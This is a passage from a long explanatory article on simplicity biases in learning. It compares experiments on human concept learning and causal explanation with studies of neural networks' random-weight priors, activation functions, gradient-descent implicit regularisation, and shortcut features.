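A learner who thought in NAND would need more evidence to reach this rule, and until then would try other rules and make the errors they imply. In a simulation of learning "there exists a smaller blue object", the model first picked out objects of the largest size, then any object with a smaller one in the set, and finally required the smaller object to be blue. People's accuracy dipped in similar ways to the model's, often on the same objects. Piantadosi and colleagues gave each concept two fixed sequences of examples, fitted the complexity weights for logical operations to people's answers on one sequence, and tested the predictions on the other.

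For concepts without words like "all" or "exists", the best language had AND, OR, NOT, "implies" and "if and only if". It explained 88% of the variation in people's answers on the sequence it was not fitted to. Removing its preference for short rules lowered this to 77%, and lowered the explained variation in the concepts' average difficulty from 60% to 6%, which is strong evidence for a simplicity bias. The evidence for the exact list of primitives is weaker. A language built from NAND did clearly worse, but a statistical test could not distinguish the best language from one with only AND, OR and NOT.

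The fit included "if and only if" but gave it a low probability, so using it adds a lot to a rule's complexity. People may well have the operation and still find rules that use it difficult. Its inclusion therefore need not conflict with Feldman's results, even though "if and only if" is exclusive-or with the answers reversed.

Piantadosi and colleagues also found that people readily quantify over objects, as in "there is another object of the same shape". Adding operations that quantify over properties ("there is some colour that they all have") made the model's predictions worse. Their claim is about what comes naturally in this task, since people can think about properties of properties. The experimenters also picked the concepts by hand. And the model was fitted to averages, while individuals often seemed to grasp a rule all at once, at different moments, or never, so a language that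 describes the average may not describe how any one person thinks.

Other experiments show how much people's sense of simplicity can differ from a count of symbols. Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs, in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, found that people don't seem to treat a rule as more complex when it uses a variable to refer to the same part twice. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, sampled people's prior over curves. A model that builds complex curves from simpler ones described the samples best, which suggests that people reuse parts outside logic puzzles too.

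### One disease or two

Everyday explanations are hard to write as formulas, so the psychologist Tania Lombrozo measured their simplicity by counting causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), participants had to explain why an alien had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease always causes only the soreness and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. When participants had no other information, 96% found the single cause, Tritchet's syndrome alone, the most satisfying explanation.

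That may just be sound reasoning about probability. If the three diseases are independent and equally common, the alien is more likely to have one of them than to have the other two together. So Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 250 had the second disease and 220 had the third. About 73 aliens should then have both the second and the third, which makes two diseases the more likely explanation. But 61% of participants still chose the single disease. In another experiment, 108 people watched individual test results on a screen instead of reading totals.

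| Odds of one disease against two | Share choosing one disease if people simply matched the odds | Totals on paper | Cases on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Participants responded to the numbers, but they started out favouring the single disease. Lombrozo estimates this prior at about 4 to 1 when participants saw totals on paper. When they saw cases on screen, it was 68%, or about 2 to 1. An extra cause therefore lowers an explanation's prior odds by one or two bits. This is a mild preference compared with the 512 to 1 produced by a nine-symbol difference between two formulas.

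The estimate describes the group rather than any one person. If everyone had a 4-to-1 prior and picked the likelier explanation, nobody would choose the single disease at odds of 1:10, but about two in five did. People must either differ a good deal or choose partly at random.

The preference also seems to distort what people remember. Among participants who saw the cases on screen at odds of 1:2, those who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo found no such difference when the odds favoured one disease or were nearly even, so she thinks the choice produced the false estimate rather than the other way round.

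In the last experiment, Lombrozo kept the odds at 2:3 and told some participants how many aliens had each pair of diseases. The share choosing one disease fell from 61% to 17%. When the question only changed from the "most satisfying" explanation to the "most likely" one, the share was 46%, not reliably different from 61%. So people mostly gave up the simpler explanation when they didn't have to do the multiplication themselves, although most could do it on a separate maths problem.

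People may also prefer simpler explanations partly because they mistakenly ignore the causes that an explanation says are absent. Suppose cause A has a probability of 60%, and causes B and C have 70% each, all independently. A is more probable than B and C together, at 60% to 49%. But when the absent causes are included, "A, and neither B nor C" has a probability of 5.4%, while "B and C, and not A" has 19.6%. *Inside Ockham's Razor* reports three studies with 982 people in the United States. According to its abstract, carried by Neuroscience News, participants tended to ignore the absent causes and sometimes preferred the simpler explanation when the complex one was more probable.

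### When people prefer the longer explanation

In Lombrozo's puzzles, the diseases always caused their symptoms, so both explanations fitted perfectly and nobody had to give up accuracy for simplicity. Outside such puzzles, adding a cause often makes the evidence more probable. Suppose a single cause is four times as probable as a pair of causes before the evidence is considered, but gives the evidence a 10% chance, while the pair gives it 80%. After the evidence is considered, the pair is twice as probable as the single cause.

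Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, propose that people handle this trade-off with two opposing rules of thumb. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable before the evidence was seen, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation*, an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that people favour simplicity more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when they do so only sometimes. Minimising description length would lead to roughly the same preference, since a complex explanation has more room to improve the fit when outcomes vary. But treating complexity as a sign of fit can mislead people, because an additional cause does not always improve the fit.

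The arrangement of the causes also matters. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations. They preferred one cause over two most strongly when explaining two independent effects, as with the alien's symptoms. The preference was modest when a single effect needed both causes, and it reversed with another causal structure. How to count causes is also open to dispute. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) count only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. If Morad's disease caused Humel infections, then an explanation that gave the alien both diseases would have only one unexplained cause.

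Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) also found conditions in which people prefer complexity. The Psychonomic Society's discussion of their work, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, points out that Occam's razor applies only when other things are equal, and that an accurate account of behaviour often has to include both genes and environment. A very short explanation may also tell people nothing they wanted to know. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, give the example of saying that a football team lost the Super Bowl "because they scored fewer points", which is true and short but would satisfy hardly anyone.

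These results weaken the idea that people just like short explanations, but not the idea that they weigh length against fit. They also show why the choice of question matters, since asking people which explanation is satisfying may measure their taste for detail, whereas the human prior concerns what they think is true.

### One measure or several?

Formula length and cause counting agree in easy cases, since "B and C" is longer than "A" and also names more causes, but they are different measures. Formula length cannot explain why people learn a category more easily than its complement, and counting causes does not rank the six types of category. The experiments do suggest a common pattern, in which people build hypotheses from reusable parts and each part adds complexity. The amount it adds seems to vary with the task, so people probably have several related measures of simplicity.

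Knowledge of the world can also outweigh all of them. Bonawitz, Chang and colleagues gave children ambiguous evidence about whether food or stress had caused a tummy ache. The children blamed food, although "stress" is just as short an explanation. They were more likely to choose stress after seeing evidence for it. Their first answers came from what they already believed about tummy aches, much as people reject the white-pixel rule because of what they know about dogs.

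The preference for simplicity appears early, but it isn't clear whether it is innate. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that preschool children preferred one cause to two while still taking account of probability. Adults doing the same task went by probability alone. Simplicity may be a default that people stop relying on once they can judge probabilities better, but even preschoolers have had years to learn that coincidences are rare. The logic experiments don't resolve the question either because, as Piantadosi and colleagues say, an adult's primitives may include shortcuts learned in childhood. The evidence on cultural differences is even more limited. Lombrozo tested students at an elite American university, Piantadosi and colleagues recruited online workers, and neither compared cultures.

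The idea that people favor simple explanations to save computation has better support, at least for causes. Lombrozo's participants mostly stopped choosing the single-disease explanation once they no longer had to work out the joint probability. Ori Friedman and colleagues ran seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 participants and found similar preferences whether people were judging a method as an explanation of an outcome or as a way to bring it about. According to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, the preference for simple explanations may come from a broader preference for efficiency. If so, part of what looks like a human prior reflects that preference rather than a belief about the world, and people might not want an AI system to copy it.

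## What do networks prefer before any training?

The prior of a small neural network can be measured almost directly, whereas psychologists have to infer the human prior from people's choices and mistakes. An experimenter draws every weight at random, runs the network on every possible input, records the outputs, then repeats this with new weights. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates the random-weight prior P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. The network has not been trained on any data, so any preference must come from its architecture and the way the experimenter draws the weights.

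Many weight settings compute the same function. Geometrically, P(f) is high if the settings that compute f fill a large part of the space of all possible weights.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes/no output. Its units apply the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Seven yes/no inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, and a function can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them.

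If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r),

so the most common one appears about once in 89 draws. This formula has no adjustable parameters, and drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the result. Extended to all 2^128 functions, it implies that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't reveal anything about functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

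The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a score based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers in a fixed order. The algorithm adds each new pattern in the string to a dictionary, and strings that need larger dictionaries get higher complexity scores. Every high-probability function had a low score. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula, the kind of measure Feldman used for people, and with two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the answer. These measures correlate with each other but rank some functions differently.

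The results fit a bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of systems that turn random inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is that anyone who knows the network's design can in principle work out the probability of every function and assign short codes to the probable ones. Together, the design and a function's code fully describe that function. If the design is easy to describe, a probable function must have a short description, so a function without one must be improbable.

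Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer image-recognition network, looking only at the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs. Simpler labelings were again more probable. They concluded that this built-in bias is the main reason networks generalise, because the rules behind real data are probably simple too.

### Simple functions are likely, but complex ones are many

The bound limits the probability of each function separately. Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so the bound does not imply that a random network will probably compute a simple function. Even a learner with no bias satisfies it. That learner gives every function a probability of 2^-128, and no function has a complexity much above 128, because a plain table of its answers takes 128 bits.

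Even a strong bias toward simple functions can be too weak to make them likely overall, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose a is one half and each function is as probable as the bound allows. A function with complexity 20 is then 2^50 times as probable as one with complexity 120, but there are about 2^100 times as many functions with complexity 120. The network is therefore about 2^50 times as likely to have a function with complexity 120 as one with complexity 20.

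Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, answer this objection by measuring the total probability at each level of complexity,

P(K) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f with complexity K.

They found that in a standard network, P(f) falls roughly as 2^-K. This offsets the growth in the number of functions as K increases, so P(K) is nearly flat.

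A much smaller case shows how such a balance can arise. In a supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite a proof about the simplest possible network, which has a single layer and outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs, with no constant added, is positive. If its weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, every possible number of yes outputs is equally likely. With three features, that number ranges from 0 to 7 (the object 000 always produces a no), so each number has a probability of one eighth. Only one function never outputs yes, so its probability is one eighth. Three functions output yes exactly once, and their probabilities add up to one eighth. Lopsided functions are individually probable because few functions have the same number of yes outputs.

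The objection is partly right, because a flat P(K) means that an untrained network is about as likely to compute a fairly complex function as a very simple one. But a flat P(K) is enough for learning, because training data eliminate complex functions much faster. Suppose the network is trained on 64 of the 128 objects. A function picked at random fits all 64 with probability 2^-64, or about 5 × 10^-20, so the complex functions that fit by luck together hold only about that fraction of the prior. A simple target whose prior probability is far above 5 × 10^-20 will easily outweigh them. Under an unbiased prior, the target has a probability of 3 × 10^-39 and is no more likely than any other of the 2^64 functions that fit.

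The balance may be less exact than it looks, because the Lempel-Ziv score only approximates a length in bits. Random strings of 128 answers scored as high as 179, although any of them can be written out in 128 bits. The flatness of the curve therefore depends partly on the complexity measure. Mingard and colleagues tried two others, one based on the proportion of yes answers and one on the length of logical formulas. The curves differed in detail, but on all three measures the standard network produced complex functions much less often than choosing functions at random would.

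### What happens when the bias weakens

A correlation between a network's simplicity bias and its success doesn't show that the bias causes the success. Earlier experiments could not settle this because the bias of a ReLU network barely changes however its weights are drawn. Doubling the weights that feed a ReLU unit just doubles its output. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh, which maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. A tanh unit responds gradually when its weights are small but acts more like a switch when they are large.

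In a deep tanh network this difference adds up from layer to layer. If the starting weights have a small spread, signals from different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and the network tends to give them all the same answer. Physicists call this the ordered regime. If the spread is large, signals from similar inputs drift apart until the network's answers to them are unrelated. This is the chaotic regime. If σ² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width of the layer, the border between the regimes is at σ = 1 for networks that add no constants to their sums. In the extreme chaotic limit, with infinitely many layers, all functions become equally probable and the bias vanishes.

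The main experiment compared ten-layer networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on the same seven-feature problem. The σ = 1 network has nearly the same prior as a ReLU network. The σ = 8 network still has a strong bias toward simple functions, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset the number of complex functions, so P(K) rises steeply with K. The σ = 8 network is therefore an example of the problem that the counting objection describes.

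Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 objects until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The σ = 8 network made many more mistakes on simple targets. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, whereas the σ = 1 network typically learned a simpler one. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data was no better than chance on any target.

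A further test discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the σ = 1 network, which rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. The σ = 1 network does well on simple targets but slightly worse than chance on complex ones, and there are so many complex targets that these small losses offset the gains on simple ones.

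### Predicting what a network will learn

A weaker bias might not be the only thing wrong with the σ = 8 network, because large starting weights could also make training itself go badly. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict what each network would learn from its prior and the data alone. If ε(f) is the share of all objects that f gets wrong, f fits m randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − ε(f))^m. By Bayes' rule, its average probability after training is then approximately proportional to

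P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m.

The second factor, the likelihood, falls quickly for an inaccurate function as the number of examples grows. A function that is wrong about one object in ten has a 19% chance of fitting 16 examples, but only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64.

Nobody can compute this sum over 2^128 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity and multiplied P(K) by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions at each level. This is a crude approximation, but using one function or fifty instead of five changed the predictions very little. They then trained each network 1,000 times, with different starting weights and training sets, and recorded the complexity of the function it learned each time.

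The predictions matched the main trends for both networks, across three targets and several sizes of training set. Both networks have the same likelihood, so the two predictions differ only because of the priors. This is good evidence that the σ = 8 network generalises poorly because of its prior, but it assumes that training produces fitting functions roughly in proportion to that prior, which needs separate evidence. The method can test the theory but can't forecast how well a network will generalise, because calculating ε(f) requires knowing the right answers in advance.

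The evidence from real images is less complete. On two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), tanh networks generalised worse as σ and the number of layers grew, and random networks with larger σ computed more complex functions of the digit images. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the network with the stronger bias. These results fit the account from the small networks, but the likelihoods were too hard to calculate, so the crucial prediction remains untested at this scale. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training method adds.

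### Simple rules that random networks avoid

An upper bound on a function's probability still allows a simple function to be rare. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five features, which describe 32 possible objects. When the objects are listed in numerical order, the function's answers are 1001 repeated eight times. This string is very regular and has a low Lempel-Ziv score, but none of 100 million random networks produced it.

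In words, the rule is "the last two features are both present or both absent". With three features, it is type II in the experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, which people found the second easiest of the six types to learn. By contrast, 0011 repeated eight times is the rule "the fourth feature is present". Nobody has shown that people would find the first rule easy among five features, and its absence from the sample only shows that its probability is probably below about one in 30 million. The average function of five features has a probability lower than that limit. But the example does show that a short description, in English or in bits, does not guarantee a function a large share of the random-weight prior. Mingard and colleagues argue that such exceptions have little of the total probability, so most random draws land fairly close to the bound.

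They also tested the odd-or-even rule, on which trained networks can do worse than chance. A likely reason is that changing any single feature reverses the correct answer, so a network that gives an object the same answer as its nearest neighbours will be wrong. In the three-feature example, the neighbours 100 and 010 both have the label 1, so such a network would wrongly label 110 as 1 too, in line with "at least one feature". People also find the odd-or-even rule hard, so the human and network priors both seem to disfavour it.

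### Changing the parts changes the preference

The tanh experiments weakened a simplicity bias by using weights that engineers would normally avoid. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked more generally which parts of a network produce the bias. They took networks with random weights and two inputs, and plotted each network's output over a grid of points as a grey-scale picture. Simple functions look like smooth gradients, and complex ones like fine texture or noise. They measured complexity by how much of the picture consists of rapid waves, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

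Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. But networks with tanh, bell-shaped or sine activations computed much more complex functions as they gained layers or their weights grew. Other common components also affected complexity.

| Component or setting | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and close relatives | lower |
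| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's signals to a standard mean and spread) | lower |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | lower |
| Number of units per layer | none |
| Larger weights | higher, except with ReLU |
| More layers | higher, except with ReLU |
| Multiplying internal signals by one another | higher |

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine parts from both ends of this table. Their attention mechanism multiplies signals together, which favours complexity, while normalisation and residual connections favour simplicity. To measure the combined effect, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, drawing new weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressible. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler,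 while changing it to tanh or sine made them more complex.

Teney and colleagues removed the preference by building a network out of waves of every frequency, with none favoured over another. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the lack of any preference makes it practically useless.

These preferences survive training. In one task, a network was given a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and trained to determine whether their sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. With a smaller M, the correct answer alternates more rapidly as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule with M = 10, but with M = 7 or 4 it could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions (the functions inside the units) learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues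 multiplied the signals entering each unit by a suitable constant. Faster alternation required a larger constant. Other activation functions failed however they were tuned, so having about the right level of complexity was not enough.

Another experiment resembles Barnes's huskies. Each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and in training the correct answer rose with both the value of the digit and the intensity of the colour. Teney and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures where only one of the two still predicted the answer. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Those with an intermediate bias did best on the digits, and pushing the bias further towards higher complexity made them worse again. The training examples were the same throughout, so changing only the constant inside the units altered which of the two rules a network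 learned.

### Where the usual bias helps and where it hurts

If ReLU is widely used only because it happened to become popular, a search should easily find a better activation function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran such a search on more than 20 datasets in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They defined an activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so that it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve the network's performance on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the shape wouldn't depend on one lucky run.

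On four standard image-classification datasets, the search produced almost no improvement. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles GELU, which is already widely used. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like shapes that worked about as well. Engineers had apparently already reached a good design for these tasks by trial and error.

The result changed when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of picking one of ten categories. The pictures and correct answers were the same, but the learned activation functions now clearly beat ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. A preference that suits a task in one format can therefore be unsuitable for the same task in another.

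Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tables of data with columns such as dates and categories. In these tables, a small change in an input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions closed the gap to the trees over 16 such datasets. Adding a separate learned function for each column sometimes put the networks ahead. Low complexity still worked best on some of the tables, so the results don't imply that networks should generally be more complex. Teney and colleagues also report gains on arithmetic tasks where ordinary networks fit their training examples long before they start to generalise. A suitable activation function could remove this delay.

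A search that rewards accuracy will find something at least as accurate as ReLU, and most of these networks were small. The stronger evidence is that accuracy and complexity rose together on some tasks and not on others, as one would expect if the ReLU bias suits only some of them. But complexity does not fully explain accuracy. On one set of photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

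Like the choice between AND-OR formulas and exclusive-OR formulas, the choice of activation function helps determine which rules are simple for a network. Christiano's point that nobody chose the network's prior to reflect their beliefs therefore needs qualifying, since engineers did select these components over many years by keeping the ones that scored well on popular benchmarks. But such benchmarks usually share the husky test's weakness of drawing test and training pictures from the same source, so this selection gave engineers little reason to prefer designs that generalise as people would.

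## What does gradient training add?

A random network's inductive biases matter in practice only if training preserves them. Gradient descent can also add new ones. We can see how in a model with only two weights.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model considers two possible causes, x1 and x2, and predicts w1x1 + w2x2. Its only training example has x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and the correct answer 5, so the model fits whenever

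w1 + 2w2 = 5.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Which pair does gradient descent find if both weights start at zero?

Let r be the error, w1 + 2w2 − 5, and let the loss be r²/2. A change in w2 affects the prediction twice as much as the same change in w1, so the gradient of the loss is r times (1, 2), and every step moves the weights along that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5, and the second moves them to (0.75, 1.5), which predicts 3.75. The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2).

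Of all the solutions that fit the data, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, or distance from zero. Every fitting solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for some number s. Because (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, the squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest when s = 0.

| Weights | Causes used | Squared norm | Prediction for x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 1 | 6.25 | 0 |
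| (5, 0) | 1 | 25 | 5 |

Someone who preferred the fewest causes, as many of Lombrozo's participants did, would choose (0, 2.5) or (5, 0). Gradient descent arrives at a solution with two causes. All three solutions fit the training example perfectly, but they make different predictions when x1 appears without x2.

The loss contains no penalty on large weights, so the preference for a small norm is an implicit regulariser. This preference depends on details unrelated to the data, such as the starting weights and the units of measurement. If the weights start at (4, 0) instead of zero, training ends at (4.2, 0.4), the fitting solution nearest to that starting point. If we measure x2 in units a tenth of the size, its value becomes 20, and training from zero ends near (0.012, 0.249). The prediction for x1 alone falls from 1 to about 0.01.

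The way the model stores its weights also affects which solution training finds. Suppose the model predicts u1²x1 + u2²x2, so that each weight is the square of an adjustable number. The gradient for each u is proportional to u, so both numbers grow by a percentage at each step, and the percentage for u2 is twice that for u1. If both start at 0.1 and the steps are small, training ends near w1 = 0.16 and w2 = 2.42, close to the one-cause solution (0, 2.5). Smaller starting values bring it closer. Given the same example, the same training method follows the least-norm rule in one architecture and nearly follows the fewest-causes rule in another.

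The least-norm result also holds for larger linear models. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a result by Zhang and colleagues for linear models with at least as many features as examples. In these models, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a random batch of examples, finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the examples.

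Deep networks are not linear, so researchers have looked for a measure to replace the norm. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021) proposes the Dirichlet energy, which is half the average squared slope of the network's function at the training points. A low value means that the output changes gently with the input. In the two-weight model the squared slope is w1² + w2², so preferring low Dirichlet energy is equivalent to the least-norm rule.

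Their explanation relies on the size of the training steps. Because real steps are not infinitely small, SGD behaves on average as if the loss included a small penalty on its own steepness, and the penalty grows with the step size. A theorem connects that steepness to the slope of the network's function, although the connection is tight only while certain combinations of weights stay small, as they usually do early in training. Dherin and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 300 units on ten points, and its final curve was close to the shortest path through them. As they had predicted, an 18-layer image network had a lower Dirichlet energy when they trained it with larger steps. But step size cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-weight model reaches (1, 2) however small its steps are.

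### Simple patterns come first

Gradient descent also learns some patterns much faster than others. In a linear model, the error can be split into independent patterns, each of which shrinks by a fixed share at every step. If one pattern loses half its error per step and another loses a twentieth, stopping training after ten steps leaves about 0.1% of the first pattern's error and about 60% of the second's.

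In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) looked for such an order in a deep network. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from the sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles between 0 and 1 and the fastest with 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast waves had larger amplitudes. Random changes to the weights also disturbed its fit to the slow waves less than its fit to the fast ones. However, fast waves became easier to learn when the inputs lay along a more winding curve, so the order depends on how the inputs are represented as well as on the function.

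Engineers can change this preference without meaning to. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested Chronos-Bolt, a transformer that forecasts time series by reading them in patches of consecutive values. They gave it a signal made of one slow wave and one fast wave. A version with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while one with single-value patches captured it much better. Large patches do well on the usual benchmarks, where slow movements carry most of the information, but can do badly on chaotic systems, where fast movements matter too.

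In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used a different measure, comparing networks with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single flat boundary. On several real and artificial tasks, they measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for at each stage of training. The linear classifier accounted for almost all of the improvement during the first passes through the data. The network then learned distinctions that no linear classifier could make, but it kept what it had learned at the start, even when training continued until it made no errors on the training set.

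A third group of experiments tests which statistics of the data networks learn first. The average brightness of each pixel is a low-order statistic, and the way many pixels vary together is a high-order one. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated artificial inputs that matched the low-order statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these inputs well early in training and later lost the ability. They also edited images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training assigned the edited images to the other class. Language models similarly learned the frequencies of single tokens and short token sequences before longer patterns.

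The editing experiment is particularly good evidence because it changed the statistics and the answers changed with them, whereas a correlation between accuracy and training time could have many other explanations. But slow waves, flat boundaries and low-order statistics are different measures of simplicity, and none of the three experiments shows that they would always rank functions in the same order.

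The order of learning also need not determine what a network finally learns, since with enough training it may learn the complex pattern too. The order matters most when the simple pattern already removes the error. In the two-weight model, the gradient is r times (1, 2), so the weights stop moving once the error r reaches zero. Similarly, a deep network that has fitted its examples with an easy feature has little error left from which to learn a harder one.

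### When an easy feature is good enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set up this situation in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made each image by stacking two pictures one above the other, one of a handwritten 0 or 1 and one of a car or truck. In training, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so either picture was enough to determine the label.

Standard image networks learned the task almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues then swapped the digits at random among the test pictures, and accuracy dropped to about chance. When they swapped the vehicles instead, accuracy hardly changed. The networks had relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles, although a network trained on the vehicles alone can tell them apart quite well.

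Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In artificial data where they controlled this number, networks again relied on the simplest feature. They could do so even when a more complex feature predicted the labels better, and this reliance lowered their accuracy on new data from the same source. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, reliably helped.

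More data might be expected to favour the better feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when it will. They treat a network as if it minimised description length. A rule that takes L bits to state and leaves d bits of uncertainty per label has a total cost, for N labels, of

L + N × d.

A simple feature has a small L and a complex but more accurate one has a small d. The complex feature becomes the cheaper choice once the number of labels exceeds

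N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex).

For instance, a colour that gives the right label 75% of the time leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If a digit's shape determines the label, and the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, the switch from colour to shape should come at about 1,230 labels. If the colour is also right every time, the denominator is zero and no amount of data will cause a switch. This is the case in the experiment with digits and vehicles, and for huskies that always stand on snow.

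To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the correct label in 75% of the pictures. The networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and switched to shape when they had more.

In another version, the examples came from two environments with opposite colour codes. Red meant "at least 5" in one and "below 5" in the other. A pattern in the last column of pixels identified the environment, but a network had to memorise 100 random patterns to use it. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so shape alone could predict at most 85% of the labels, while the pattern and colour together determined every label. Networks trained on a moderate number of examples relied on shape. With much more data, they used the pattern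 and colour instead, and would fail in an environment whose patterns they had never seen.

A preference for simplicity can therefore protect a network from relying on a complicated clue that works only in the training environment, though it can also lead the network to rely on a simple clue with the same flaw. In this experiment, limiting the data kept the network using the rule that people would want. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across many settings of noise and complexity.

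The strong correlation depends on how Marty and colleagues measured L. They trained networks of the same kind on each feature separately and added up the extra error, in bits, that the networks made before they had learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if such a network learns it from few examples. The theory successfully predicts which of several competing features wins, but nobody can use it to tell which features are simple without training networks. The tests also used networks with only two hidden layers and candidate rules that each used separate features, while real networks shifted gradually and mixed features around the switching point.

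Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data should make complex features easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of what it needs. If so, a pretrained network would stop relying on an easy clue after fewer examples than an untrained one. The researchers did not test this, but it matters for current systems because nearly all of them start from a pretrained model.

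### Short formulas in a network

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) addresses more directly whether the logical rules that are easy for people are also easy for a network. It uses a toy network whose workings match logical formulas exactly. Each weight in the first layer is −1, 0 or 1. A hidden unit switches on only if every feature with weight 1 is present and every feature with weight −1 is absent, so it calculates an AND. The output unit combines the hidden units with OR and may reverse the result. The number of non-zero weights in the first layer equals the length of the formula.

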